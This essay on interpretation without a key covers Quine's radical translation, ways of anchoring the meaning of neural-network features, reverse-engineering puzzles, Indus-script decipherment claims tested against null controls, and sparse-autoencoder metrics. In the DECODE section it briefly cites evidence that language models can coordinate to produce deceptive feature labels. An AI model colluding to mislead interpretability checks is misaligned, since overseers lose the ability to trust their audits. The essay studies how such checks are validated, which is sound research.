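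The linguist starts with sentences about visible events, such as "That's a rabbit" or "It's raining". The linguist then cuts these sentences into recurring pieces, matches the pieces to English words, and uses the matches to guess at sentences about things nobody can point to. This takes a lot of guesswork, which the linguist limits by assuming that the speakers are mostly sensible, so a translation that has them saying obvious falsehoods is probably wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues make much the same assumption in their method for whale calls, and use a language model to judge what is sensible.

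Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this tradition with neural networks, starting from two of Quine's successors. Donald Davidson asked in 1973 how someone could work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis replied in 1974, allowing the interpreter every physical fact about the speaker, a man called Karl. Lewis admitted that this was not a real-life task, because nobody knows a person that completely. Chalmers points out that researchers come close to having such complete knowledge of a neural network.

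### What questions can't settle

Quine concluded that a speaker's yes and no answers cannot settle what "gavagai" refers to. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, such as its ear. The speaker will therefore give the same answers whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part".

To find out whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", a linguist could point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives Quine's reply that the linguist must first translate "is the same as". The speaker's phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case a yes fits both translations. Many philosophers find this reply unconvincing, and Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor both tried to strengthen the objection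 to Quine.

Quine also had a general method, which amounts to applying Putnam's shuffling of cities to a live speaker's words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he suggested replacing each physical object with all of space and time except that object, and adjusting every predicate to match. A sentence about the family dog is then about everything except the dog, but is true in the same circumstances as before. Asking the speaker which she means doesn't help, because the linguist can reinterpret her answer in the same way.

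Noam Chomsky objected that every science is in this position, since several theories fit the data. Quine replied that translation has a further problem. Even someone who had settled every question of physics, including the state of the speaker's nerves, would still have a choice of translations, so Quine concluded that there is no fact about which one is right. If he was correct, access to a network's weights and activations doesn't solve the problem, because he had already assumed that the linguist has equivalent knowledge of a human speaker.

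Quine was defending two claims, and there is much stronger evidence for one than the other. The first is that the reference of individual words is open even if the overall import of every sentence is fixed. The recipe with the dog more or less proves this. The second is that whole sentences have rival translations that differ in what they tell the listener. In *Word and Object*, Quine described this as a rearrangement of all the sentences in a language that doesn't change anything the speaker is disposed to say, even though the sentences that change places are not equivalent. Nobody has produced a natural example of this, and he later called the claim a "conjecture".

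Davidson thought the uncertainty about reference was harmless. Someone who always took "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and adjusted the predicates to match, would never go wrong. He would be like someone who measures temperature in Celsius while others use Fahrenheit. Quine agreed that translation works in practice. He judged a translation by whether it allowed smooth conversation, and his only doubt was whether just one translation would pass that test.

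The same reasoning makes much of Quine's problem harmless for networks. Suppose a feature is active whenever a text mentions a rabbit. Whether it stands for rabbits or for undetached rabbit parts makes no difference to any prediction about the network. But a researcher can test whether it stands for rabbits, for pets or for the letters *r-a-b-b-i-t* by checking whether it is active on "bunny", "hamster" and "Welsh rabbit" (melted cheese on toast).

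Davidson noticed another ambiguity that is harder to dismiss. If someone calls emeralds "blue", either they mean green by "blue" or they have a false belief about emeralds, and their behaviour may fit both explanations. Likewise, if the rabbit feature is also active for some hares, it may stand for rabbits and sometimes be wrong, or stand for a broader group of animals and be right. Testing more inputs will show which animals activate the feature, but not which of those activations are mistakes.

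### The anchors of a language model

Chalmers sorts theories of what an internal state represents by whether they emphasise information or use. In information-based theories, a state represents cats if it is active when cats are present. In use-based theories, it represents cats if it leads to behaviour directed at cats, such as talking about them. Information-based theories work fairly well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as addition or democracy. Use-based theories work better for abstract ideas but often leave several interpretations open. Most of a language model's anchors supply evidence about either information or use.

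| Anchor | What it can tie down | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Token table | Which piece of text each input and output number stands for | What the layers in between compute |
| Inputs | What makes a feature active | Which of two things it tracks if they always occur together, and whether the network uses it |
| Outputs | What the network does with a given text | How it does it, since several circuits can fit one behaviour |
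| Interventions | Which internal values change the answer, if people can read the answer | Whether the effect extends beyond the cases tried |
| Training data | Which patterns the network had a chance to learn | Which of them it learned |

The token table, which is easy to overlook, links a language model's numbers to text. A separate program cuts text into short pieces, called tokens, and uses this fixed table to replace each with a number. The same table converts the model's output back into text. If the table were lost, we would see only numbers going in and coming out.

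If the token table were lost, the finder could probably reconstruct it from the model's output. This would be a Type I problem, provided the finder guessed that the language was English. For a table of 50,000 tokens, the uncertainty about which number stands for which token is log₂(50,000!), or about 708,000 bits. At 1.5 bits per letter and four letters per token, a token of English carries about 6 bits out of a possible 15.6, which leaves 9.6 bits of redundancy. By Shannon's formula, about 74,000 tokens would be enough. That is roughly the length of a short novel, and the model could generate it in an afternoon. Rare tokens would take longer, for the same reason that five signs in Napoleon's letter are still ambiguous.

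Interventions are less reliable than they look. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues searched for where the language model GPT-J stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They altered the weights of a middle layer so that the model's answers placed the tower in Rome, and the model then also generated advice to fly to Rome to see it. But Chalmers reports that the change worked in only one direction. When the prompt was about a tower in Rome, the altered model did not supply the Eiffel Tower's name. The researchers had found something that affects the model's answers to certain wordings, but they may not have found where it stores the fact.

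Chalmers finds a stronger case in work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network on the board game Othello. Their probes could read from the activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. When the researchers changed the pattern for one square from black to white, the network chose moves that suited a white piece there, so the information in the activations and the network's use of it supported the same interpretation. Li's group knew the rules of Othello and could label every square of every position, an advantage nobody has with a general language model.

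Training data helps with interpretation if, as some theories hold, a state represents whatever it correlated with while the network was learning. The data also shows which inputs are normal for the network. But developers of commercial models often keep their training data secret, and even a complete copy would contain far more patterns than any network learns.

None of these anchors attaches directly to a feature in a middle layer. Researchers know what goes into the network and what comes out, and they have to work inwards from there, much as Quine's linguist begins with sentences about rabbits and rain. It is easier to judge how much of this knowledge they need from cases in which someone has taken some of it away.

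### Casper's hidden rule

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, complained that people who reverse-engineered networks nearly always picked tasks they already understood. He published two small networks but withheld the rules he had used to label their training examples. One network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes that clearly didn't depend on which digit was shown. He challenged others to recover the rule from the network and explain how the network carried it out.

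By May, a small group had solved both. For the picture network, they plotted the activations of 200 neurons along their main directions of variation, and the points formed a V. Pictures in one class lay near the corner of the V, and those in the other lay along its two arms. Casper had provided a handwritten 1 as a hint, and it was the picture furthest along one arm. After some trial and error, the solvers found that the negative of this picture, with light and dark reversed, lay in the direction of the other arm. The rule was to put a picture in one class if it closely resembled the 1 or its negative, and in the other class otherwise.

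The solvers' version of the rule agreed with 96.2% of the network's answers. The network had learned the rule imperfectly, with about 95.6% accuracy on new pictures. The solvers then tested their explanation by swapping neurons' activations between pictures that the explanation treated as interchangeable, and 93–94% of the network's answers stayed the same. Casper confirmed the solution.

Here the task was hidden, but the inputs were pictures that people could look at, and one of the pictures was a clue. If the solvers had seen only lists of pixel values in scrambled order, they might still have found a V, a template and its opposite, but they would not have known that the template was a 1.

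### A network under a burial mound

Jane Street, a trading firm that also does AI research, removed more anchors in a puzzle it published in early 2025. In the cover story, a hiker found a pile of tensors, or arrays of numbers, under a neolithic burial mound. Solvers got the complete network, with its weights. They could type in any text, but the output was 0 for almost everything, including the sample input "vegetable dog". There was no training data because nobody had trained the network.

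A university student called Alex noticed this last point at once, because all the weights were whole numbers. He started with the last two layers, as the puzzle suggested. The second-to-last layer held three copies of the same 16 numbers, each compared with a slightly different threshold. A ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. For each of the 16 positions, with *v* for the number that arrived and *x* for a number built into the layer, the network computed

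ReLU(*v* − *x* − 1) − 2 ReLU(*v* − *x*) + ReLU(*v* − *x* + 1).

For whole numbers, this is 1 if *v* equals *x* and 0 otherwise:

| *v* − *x* | First term | Second term | Third term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −4 | 3 | 0 |

The last layer added up the 16 results and subtracted 15, so it gave a positive number only if all 16 matched. Alex now knew that the network was checking whether something equalled a particular string of 16 bytes (whole numbers from 0 to 255), and he could read the string off the weights. He didn't know what the other 2,500 or so layers did to the text before the check.

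He tried to avoid the question by having a computer solve for the input. He rewrote the network as a set of equations in whole numbers, with an extra variable for each ReLU to record whether it had cut off a negative value, and gave them to a solver, which didn't finish. He then found that most of the neurons in about 1,500 layers only copied a value forward. Merging them shrank the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. Finally, he worked out the largest value each neuron could reach and switched to a different kind of solver, which reduced the yes-or-no variables from 200,000 to 20,000 in a day and then stopped making progress.

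Alex then thought about the puzzle's makers. They must have intended it to have an answer, and they had chosen a function that a computer couldn't simply run backwards. That suggested a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of bytes and is very hard to reverse. The layer widths repeated exactly, in 32 stretches of 48 layers each, and he learned from ChatGPT that common hash functions also work in 32 blocks.

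This was a weak clue, since the usual description of MD5, the function he eventually identified, has 64 steps. He got much better evidence by typing in some text, computing several well-known hashes of it with ordinary programs, and comparing them with the numbers arriving at the second-to-last layer. Those numbers matched the MD5 hash and none of the others. The sixteen bytes of an MD5 hash can take about 3 × 10³⁸ values, so a chance match was practically impossible.

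Alex still had to find text with the right MD5 hash. Hints in the puzzle suggested two lowercase English words, and Jane Street had deliberately made the answer short enough to find by trying combinations. Alex had already tried a list of the 10,000 most common words, but a longer list gave him "bitter lesson", a reference to a well-known essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton.

| Where it came from | What Alex learned |
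|---|---|
| The weights | A person had built the network; it checks for 16 particular bytes; its layers repeat 32 times |
| Running the network | The bytes that reach the check are the MD5 hash of the input |
| Prior knowledge | Hash functions exist and are hard to reverse; how to compute MD5; the puzzle has an answer; the answer is in English |

Identifying the network's function as MD5 required the last row. Someone who had never heard of hash functions could in principle have traced all the layers and correctly written out the same procedure without knowing that it was a famous one. Someone who knew MD5 very well might have recognised its built-in constants in the weights without running the network, but that would only have meant relying less on the second row and more on the third.

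Once Alex had a working MD5 program to use as a reference, he could label the inside of the network quickly. He recorded the values of each variable in the program, searched the network for neurons with the same values, and matched range after range. An anchor made of one comparison thus supported many labels. The labels also showed him where the network and the program differed. For inputs longer than 32 characters, the network gave the wrong hash because a circuit in the first seven layers stored the length incorrectly. The designers had not known about this bug.

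### The shuffled layers

Jane Street's next puzzle, early in 2026, came with data but almost no clue to what the data meant. In the puzzle's story, someone had dropped a "trading model" and it had fallen into 97 pieces, and solvers had to put the layers back in order. They had 10,000 rows of figures in 48 columns, named only "measurement_0" to "measurement_47", along with the original network's predictions and the true values.

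The network was a chain of 48 blocks, each with an input layer and an output layer, followed by a final layer that was recognisable from its shape. There are 48! ways to match the input layers to the output layers and 48! ways to order the blocks, or about 10¹²² combinations in all. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, found a way to match the layers from the weights alone.

Each block adds something to the numbers it receives and passes on the result. Training tends to keep the numbers from growing or shrinking much as they go through the network. Suppose a block turned a single number *x* into (1 + *r*)*x*. To keep the size the same on average, the average of (1 + *r*)² must be 1, and expanding the square gives

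2 × average(*r*) = −average(*r*²).

So *r* must be negative on average, which means each block partly cancels what it receives. With 48 numbers instead of one, the cancellation appears as negative entries along the diagonal of the matrix made by multiplying a block's two layers together. Layers from different blocks don't produce this pattern. Park scored every possible pair by how much its diagonal stood out. All 48 correct pairs scored at least 1.76, and none of the 2,256 wrong ones scored above 0.58.

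To find the order, Park first sorted the blocks by the size of their output weights, since later blocks tend to make larger changes. Park then swapped neighbouring blocks whenever the swap brought the network's output closer to the recorded predictions, and the error reached zero after 72 swaps. *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* (2026) describes another solution, which its author found with heavy use of Claude Code and web search turned off.

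Prior knowledge helped here too. Park noticed the diagonal pattern by training a new network of the same design on the same data, which provided a reference with its layers already in order. But the method did not depend on what the measurements represented. Park tried to find out, judged it "very difficult, if not impossible", and suspected that the data might be synthetic.

### The alien file

In the summer of 2022, the organiser of a contest on the forum LessWrong posted a file, presented it as a message from aliens, and gave readers two weeks to work out how it had been generated. The contest involved no neural network. The readers had a fixed text and nobody to question, like Gelb's decipherer, and they solved the problem in two days.

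The participants began by counting. Every eighth byte in the file was nearly always 63, 64, 191 or 192, so the bytes probably came in groups of eight. One participant recognised the standard format in which computers store decimal numbers. Read in that format, the file was a list of 2,095 numbers, starting with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5.

Readers noticed that some numbers were half of an earlier one and that a number was often followed by its negative. The rule behind these patterns works through the list in order, taking two adjacent numbers, *x* and *y*, at each step. If either has an absolute value above 2, the rule appends *x*/2 to the list and moves on by one place. Otherwise, it appends *xy* + 1, *x* − *y* and *y* − *x*, and moves on by two. For example, the pair 1.3 and 2.1 gives 0.65, the pair 2.1 and −0.5 gives 1.05, and the pair −0.5 and 0.65 gives 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. One reader wrote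 a short program from this rule that reproduced the whole file exactly.

The number format was an anchor, so the contest is not a counterexample to Gelb. Engineers on Earth agreed on that format, and an alien would have no reason to use it. The organiser later regretted the choice, partly because the cover story had led some people to reject the correct format, and concluded that the contest had been a little too easy. The file also contained every number the rule had produced, which helped the solvers.

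### A rule without a subject

In each of these successes, people could test the answer without a translation, which decipherers of Type III texts cannot do. Park knew the layers were in the right order because the error was zero. The reader on LessWrong knew the rule was right because a few lines of code produced 16,760 correct bytes. Ferrara and Tamburini's complaint that validation may be impossible doesn't apply to a claim about how something was computed, at least when there is enough output to compare.

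It still applies to claims about what the numbers stand for. Park could rebuild a network perfectly without learning whether it dealt with share prices, the weather or nothing at all. The numbers in the alien file stood for nothing, so Park had no reference left to find. Internal evidence settled the inventory and the relations, but it did not settle reference.

Running a network also counts as internal evidence. As with the electronic-nose network, a run becomes an anchor only when someone knows what the input or the output means. The view that networks always come with anchors is most persuasive when it confuses access to a network with outside information about it. Even access can be limited. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set a contest in which entrants predict the average output of networks from their weights, with too little computation allowed to find the answer by running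 the networks many times. Those networks have random weights and contain no concepts to recover.

The puzzles are also a biased sample, because people made them to be solved and left hints. Alex made the most progress when he asked what a puzzle designer would do, but training has no designer who picks a famous function and expects someone to recognise it. Casper's networks and the shuffled one were trained, so they are better evidence, but they were tiny, and Casper's rule could be stated in one sentence.

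For networks in everyday use, the view is mostly right about inputs and outputs, because whoever supplies the inputs and acts on the outputs usually knows what they are. It is less convincing about features in the middle of the network. The view also depends on the records people keep, which can be lost without any change to the network. Someone at Jane Street presumably knows what "measurement_0" is, or that it is made up, and could tell Park in one sentence.

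## Can a system without the meaning pass the tests?

No one who could explain the Indus script is still alive. About 4,000 years ago, people in what is now Pakistan and north-west India carved its signs on small stone seals, often above a picture of an animal. Iravatham Mahadevan's 1977 catalogue covers 2,906 inscribed objects and 417 different signs, but a typical text has fewer than five signs. Scholars have no bilingual text and don't know what language the Indus people spoke. In January 2025 the government of Tamil Nadu, in southern India, announced a million-dollar prize for a decisive decipherment.

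With so little outside information, anyone who claims to read the script must rely mostly on internal tests, such as whether the signs follow one another as words do, or whether one set of sign values makes sense of many texts. On the optimistic view of decipherment, a false reading should fail such tests once there is enough text. A null control can check this by applying the same test to material known to lack what the test is meant to detect. If that material also passes, a pass is weaker evidence than it seemed.

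### Order without speech

In 2004 Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that the Indus signs don't record speech. *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?* (Nair, 2026) lists their four main reasons: the texts are too short, they have no long repeated formulas, too many signs occur only once, and the signs are distributed the way heraldic emblems might be.

The computer scientist Rajesh Rao and his colleagues answered in 2009 with a measure called conditional entropy. It gives the average uncertainty about the next sign for someone who knows the current one:

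*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*) log₂ *p*(*y*|*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is how often sign *x* occurs, *p*(*y*|*x*) is how often *y* comes next, and the sum runs over all pairs of signs. Suppose a script has four signs. If each sign always has the same successor, the next sign is certain and *H* is 0. If all four are equally likely to come next, *H* is 2 bits. Languages fall in between, because grammar and vocabulary restrict what comes next without fully determining it. Rao's group found that the Indus texts fell in the same range as the languages they tested.

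The linguist Mark Liberman objected that a system that isn't a language can easily fall in this range, and Sproat gave an example. In a version with four signs, someone picks each sign at random, with probability 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second, and 1/8 for each of the other two. Knowing the current sign doesn't help predict the next one, yet *H* is 1.75 bits, only because some signs are more common than others.

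Nair repeated Rao's measurement and got a similar value. Shuffling the signs within each inscription gave a clearly higher value, so the order of the signs isn't random. But postal addresses and strings of military insignia aren't randomly ordered either, and Nair doesn't claim to have settled the debate.

### An invented bureaucracy

A better control would be a set of inscriptions that are as orderly and meaningful as the Indus seals might be, but that certainly don't record speech. Nikhil Raghavendra, an independent researcher, built such a control in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment* (2026). It is a program called SIGIL that writes seal inscriptions for a fictional administration.

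A SIGIL text can name a patron god with some of the god's epithets, then a guild and a rank, then goods with tally marks, and end with an emblem that validates the seal. One text names a god called Tortoise-Flood, followed by the emblem of the potters' guild, the sign for grain, a single tally and a closing sign. It records that a potter under that god's patronage is entitled to one measure of grain. No sign stands for a sound or a word, so there is no correct way to read the text aloud. The main collection has 3,000 texts, averaging 4.6 signs each, and uses 419 different signs.

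Before running any tests, Raghavendra listed 54 methods that researchers had applied to the Indus script. He counted a method towards the exact score only if he could reproduce its published Indus result from public data and its authors had given a definite rule for interpreting that result. Six methods qualified, and SIGIL got the same result as the Indus texts on all six.

| Test | Indus | SIGIL |
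|---|---|---|
| When a sign recurs within a text, how often the two are side by side (above 0.10 counts as non-linguistic) | 0.575 | 0.646 |
| Direction of writing, from how varied the signs are at each end of a text (two tests) | Right to left | Right to left |
| Fit to standard models of word frequency (three tests) | Rejected | Rejected |

The six-out-of-six result is less impressive than it sounds, because none of these tests classifies the Indus texts as language. The repetition test, which Sproat proposed, classifies both collections as non-linguistic, and a right-to-left result shows only the direction of writing. The word-frequency tests show that both collections fit certain models badly. Raghavendra acknowledges that the six tests overlap, since they come from only three families of methods.

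The stronger evidence comes from 18 other methods, including the ones people had cited in favour of language. The descriptions of these methods left out some details, so Raghavendra had to fill them in and did not count the results as exact.

| Measure | Indus | SIGIL |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that account for 80% of text beginnings | 82 | 39 |
| Signs that account for 80% of text endings | 23 | 10 |
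| Steepness of the drop from common to rare signs (Zipf–Mandelbrot exponent) | 2.59 | 2.57 |
| How often a deleted sign is on a model's shortlist of likely candidates | 74% | 85% |
| Reciprocity (how often signs that occur in one order also occur in reverse) | 0.148 | 0.145 |

SIGIL's conditional entropy was 3.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), between the values for English letters (2.4) and English words (3.9). This is because its sequences, like those of languages, are only partly predictable. After a god's name, for example, an epithet is likely, but several are possible.

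The worst result was for a classifier that Rob Lee and colleagues used in 2010 to argue that the symbols on Pictish stones in Scotland were writing. It classifies SIGIL as "writing: syllables" and scores it further above the threshold than the Pictish symbols. It still classifies SIGIL as writing after the signs have been shuffled, and it does the same for sequences of dice rolls that Sproat tried. It classifies English words as letters. Given these errors, it is hard to see what the classifier could show about the Pictish symbols.

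Raghavendra designed SIGIL with the published tests in mind, so its success was no surprise. He acknowledges this but argues that SIGIL is still a valid counterexample, because if only a language could pass the tests, nobody could build a non-language that passed them. He also tried 27 combinations of three of the settings, and the classifier's result never changed.

The complaint has more force against the stronger conclusion that passing the tests is no evidence of language. Suppose nine in ten languages pass some test. If nine in ten emblem systems also pass, a pass is no evidence either way. If only one in a hundred do, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of language by 90. SIGIL shows only that the share of emblem systems that pass isn't zero. Estimating that share would require a representative collection of emblem systems, and Raghavendra says that neither he nor the studies he evaluated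 supply one. He also says that SIGIL doesn't settle what the Indus signs are.

### Reading SIGIL in three languages

Raghavendra then tried to decipher SIGIL as if it were a real script. His program assigned a letter to each sign, and several signs could share the same letter. It searched for the assignment that turned the most inscriptions into strings of dictionary words with no letters left over. He ran it separately for English, Sanskrit and Tamil.

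He also fitted keys to part of the collection and tested them on inscriptions the program had not used. The table gives the share of texts that could be read completely.

| Language | All texts | Unseen texts | All texts, random keys | Shuffled texts, original key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 74% | 7% | 72% |
| Sanskrit | 88% | 61% | 6% | 86% |
| Tamil | 68% | 44% | 9% | 47% |

These are three incompatible readings of texts that are not in any language. For example, one inscription is a single sign that names the god Ibex-Flood. The program read it as the English word *i* and counted the inscription as fully read.

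Random keys are a misleading control because they make a key found by search look like a discovery. With an English key, 83% of the texts can be read, compared with 7% for random keys. Most of that gap comes from the search, since the best of a huge number of keys will nearly always beat one picked by chance.

Unseen texts are a better test, and Gelb recommended something similar. Scores fall on these texts but stay above those of random keys. Raghavendra also tried a looser version of Sanskrit, in which the program could add the vowel *a* where convenient and attach grammatical endings mechanically, giving it more than 2.6 million word forms to choose from. The program read 97% of all texts with the resulting key, and 93% of the unseen texts with a key fitted without them. When texts are this short and nearly any string of letters is a word, a decipherer can pass Gelb's test with a meaningless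 key.

Disagreement among the keys showed that the readings were spurious. Raghavendra fitted six loose Sanskrit keys to different random samples of the texts. Each produced readings for more than 93.5% of the collection, but on average two keys agreed on only 9.3% of the sign values. For signs that occur once or twice, they agreed less often than chance would predict. If the texts had been in Sanskrit, at least the common signs should have kept the same values from one sample to the next.

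Checking whether a key is stable requires no bilingual text and no knowledge of what the signs mean, so it is an internal test. It can expose a false reading but can't confirm a true one, because a biased method could arrive at the same wrong values every time.

### The Sanskrit claim

Raghavendra modelled this experiment on a real claim. In *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script* (2024), yajnadevam treated the inscriptions as one long cryptogram and matched them to a Sanskrit dictionary. He says the method can read every inscription and produces grammatically correct Sanskrit. His main argument against luck is that the texts are much longer than the unicity distance, the length beyond which a cipher in a known language should have only one solution.

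By yajnadevam's formula, about 627 signs of SIGIL would be enough for a decipherment. SIGIL has 13,717 signs, nearly 22 times as many, but it has no solution. The formula assumes that the text contains a message in the chosen language, which is what yajnadevam needed to prove.

Nehrdich (2025), who works on software for Sanskrit, tried a different check in *Most recent iteration of the same claim*. He reasoned that a program for analysing Sanskrit grammar should be able to analyse yajnadevam's sentences. On passages from real Vedic texts, the program failed less than 10% of the time to produce a valid sentence structure. On yajnadevam's Sanskrit, it failed about as often as it did on German and more often than on Latin. Nehrdich spent one evening on this and calls it a rough indication, but the gap between the Vedic passages and yajnadevam's Sanskrit is large.

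The test works because yajnadevam searched for dictionary words, and a string of dictionary words needn't form a sentence. It also requires a language with a known grammar, and he named one. For Di Mino's extinct Semitic language, such a program could only use the grammar that his own readings imply.

### The Tamil claim

On 24 November 2026 Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced on X that he had deciphered the Indus script with the AI assistant Claude. According to National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026), Claude first replied that decipherment was impossible without a Rosetta Stone. Raj remembered that Linear B had been deciphered without one, asked how it was done, and set out to imitate the method.

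His preprint assumes that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals contain names and titles. It divides each seal into an opener, a middle, a count and a closer. Claude identified what the signs seemed to depict, such as a fish, and looked for matching words in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, a language family spoken mainly in eastern India. It then judged which language's proper names fitted the seals best. As a control, Raj and his collaborators scrambled the signs and tested each language again.

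Raj reports that Tamil fits best, while "Sanskrit and Munda fall short". He says that he can read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions, and that the 150 signs he has deciphered make up 86% of the legible ones.

The assumption about names is open to dispute. *Asynchronous Barter, Periodic Reconciliation* (2026) cites Bahata Ansumali Mukhopadhyay as having established that the inscriptions contain no names of people or places, and reports statistics that agree. "Established" seems too strong for a script that nobody can read. But if Mukhopadhyay is right, Raj's method looks for names that aren't there, and future decipherers won't have names to anchor their readings, as Ventris and Desset did.

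A more general worry is that the method allows too many choices. Suppose each of the five pictures on a seal could be read as any of three words. That gives 3⁵ = 243 possible readings, and if one in fifty would pass for a name and title, about five will look right. A sign has to keep its meaning from one seal to the next, which rules out many of these choices for common signs but very few for rare ones.

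Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, suspected that someone could game the method by choosing "picture-friendly" names, and ran Raj's code with Japanese. Japanese names suit the method well. Ishikawa, for example, means "stone river", and Yamada means "mountain field". Garlapati found that the same seal could be read in Japanese too, and concluded that the script has not been cracked.

One seal is weak evidence, because a wrong key can easily produce a reading of a single short text. Japanese would have to score about as well as Tamil across the whole collection to show that Tamil's score means nothing. But Garlapati's test is the right kind of control. Rao, whose own work started much of the statistical debate, told National Geographic that people should not dismiss new methods out of hand, "but we do need rigor and peer review". The reading remains an unconfirmed proposal.

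### Scrambling the signs or swapping the language

Raj's scrambled seals look like a reasonable control, but SIGIL shows what is wrong with them. The Tamil key for SIGIL could read 68% of the texts in their original order, and only 47% after Raghavendra shuffled them. Someone relying on this control would have concluded that the key had picked up something real. It had, but only the habits of an imaginary bureaucracy, which puts gods near the beginning of a text and validating emblems at the end. (The shuffle would have exposed the Sanskrit reading, which fell only from 88% to 86%.)

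Raj's pattern of opener, middle, count and closer resembles the structure of SIGIL's texts. Scrambling destroys this pattern, so a reading that depends on it will probably do worse on scrambled seals even if it assumes the wrong language. The control can rule out the idea that the signs are in random order, which hardly anyone believes.

Swapping the language changes only the disputed part of the claim. The texts, the order of their signs, the pattern and the search all stay the same. Raj did this when he compared Tamil with Sanskrit and Munda, but beating two rivals isn't enough. On SIGIL, where all three languages are wrong, Sanskrit beat Tamil by 20 percentage points. We can't tell whether Tamil's lead on the Indus seals is large until we know how widely the scores of wrong languages vary.

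Japanese is a useful choice because nobody thinks it is the language of the Indus script, so its score shows how the method scores a wrong language. Testing many such languages would be better than testing one. If the method ranked Tamil above 99 languages with no connection to the Indus valley, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 100, assuming all 100 languages were equally likely to come top.

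For the swap to be fair, each language also needs a similar supply of names, the same freedom to alter them, and as much effort put into the search. Raghavendra's English dictionary had nearly 197,000 words and his Tamil dictionary 51,000, which may be part of the reason English did better. Equal effort is hard to achieve when someone has worked with an AI assistant for weeks on the language they believe in and for an afternoon on each of the others.

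### A network that has learned nothing

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because they look for readable patterns in material whose meaning they don't know. A sparse autoencoder typically produces between 16,384 and 262,144 features, far too many for people to examine one by one. Researchers therefore give a language model some passages that activate a feature and ask it to write an explanation, such as "mentions of mathematics". To score the explanation, they test how well a language model can use it to distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that don't.

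The natural null control is a network with random weights. It has the same layers as a language model but is untrained, so it has learned no concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues used this control in a 2025 paper on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They first called the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Their later title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, states the result more carefully because it identifies the scores as the problem.

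A network can have readable features without having learned anything. Even an untrained network starts by replacing each token with a list of numbers, and it uses the same list whenever that token occurs. If the lists are random and have 512 numbers each, the cosine similarity between two of them is typically about 1/√512, or 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical in direction. So each token gets its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. Random layers then transform these lists in a fixed way, and much of the difference between tokens can survive.

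A sparse autoencoder is designed to find directions that are active only some of the time. It could find one that is active whenever the text contains "bridge". A language model would explain this direction as "mentions of bridges", and the explanation would correctly predict which passages activate it. The explanation would be true, but the pattern was already in the text, and the network only preserved it.

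SIGIL passes the tests for language for much the same reason. In both cases the test detects real organisation that people had assumed could only come from one source. As with SIGIL, the result doesn't show that the features of trained networks are spurious. A trained network's features could reflect what it learned and still get the same score as a random network's, because the score doesn't measure the difference.

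Interventions can measure whether a network uses the information found in it. A random network would fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that the network use the information, because it has no performance for an intervention to damage. It would also fail the test that Templeton and colleagues applied to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because its output is gibberish however its features are changed.

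### When language models grade the explanations

Even in a trained network, a good score may not be reliable. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that language models both write the explanations and grade them, with very little human checking. Nobody has the correct explanations to compare them with. The paper also cites evidence that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels that look interpretable.

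DECODE is a program that helps researchers find out what went wrong with a feature. Three methods generate explanations for each feature, and three measures score them. A researcher looks at where these agree, inspects some features by hand and sorts them into five categories. The program learns from those decisions and labels the remaining features.

| Category | What it means | Source of the problem |
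|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The explanations match what activates the feature | None |
| Missed syntax | They miss a shared form, such as a prefix | Explanation |
| Missed context | They miss a shared topic or tone | Explanation |
| Noisy activation | The passages have nothing in common | Autoencoder |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Autoencoder |

The last category is the hardest to notice. Suppose one feature is active for "integral" and "algebra" and another for "derivative" and "theorem", with no principle behind the division. Viewed alone, each looks like a mathematics feature. Only someone who compares the two will see that neither stands for mathematics.

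Kim and colleagues tried the program with three experts on 16,384 features. Its weak point is that it treats agreement as a sign of reliability. They acknowledge that the methods for writing explanations may share biases, and they added the separate scores for that reason. However, those scores also depend on language models.

DECODE also can't replace the random network. Its categories describe whether an explanation matches what activates a feature, so the bridge feature in an untrained network would count as well explained. It would be more informative to run the whole procedure on a trained and an untrained network and compare how many features fall into each category.

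### Which control for which claim

A null control has to lack the particular thing that someone claims to have found, and keep as much as possible of everything else.

| Claim | Suitable null control | What a clear difference would still leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The signs are in a meaningful order | The same texts with the signs shuffled | Whether they record speech |
| The signs record speech | Emblem systems that nobody designed to pass the test | Which language |
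| The signs record Tamil | The same method with many unrelated languages | Whether the language is a relative of Tamil |
| A feature reflects what the network learned | The same method on a network with random weights | What the feature stands for |
| A feature stands for mathematics | Rival explanations, such as "physics" or "long words", for the same feature | Whether the right explanation was among the rivals |

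The last control is the closest equivalent in networks to swapping the language, because it keeps the feature the same and changes only its proposed meaning. It would also help with the split mathematics features, since "mathematics" would fit both about equally well, but only partly.

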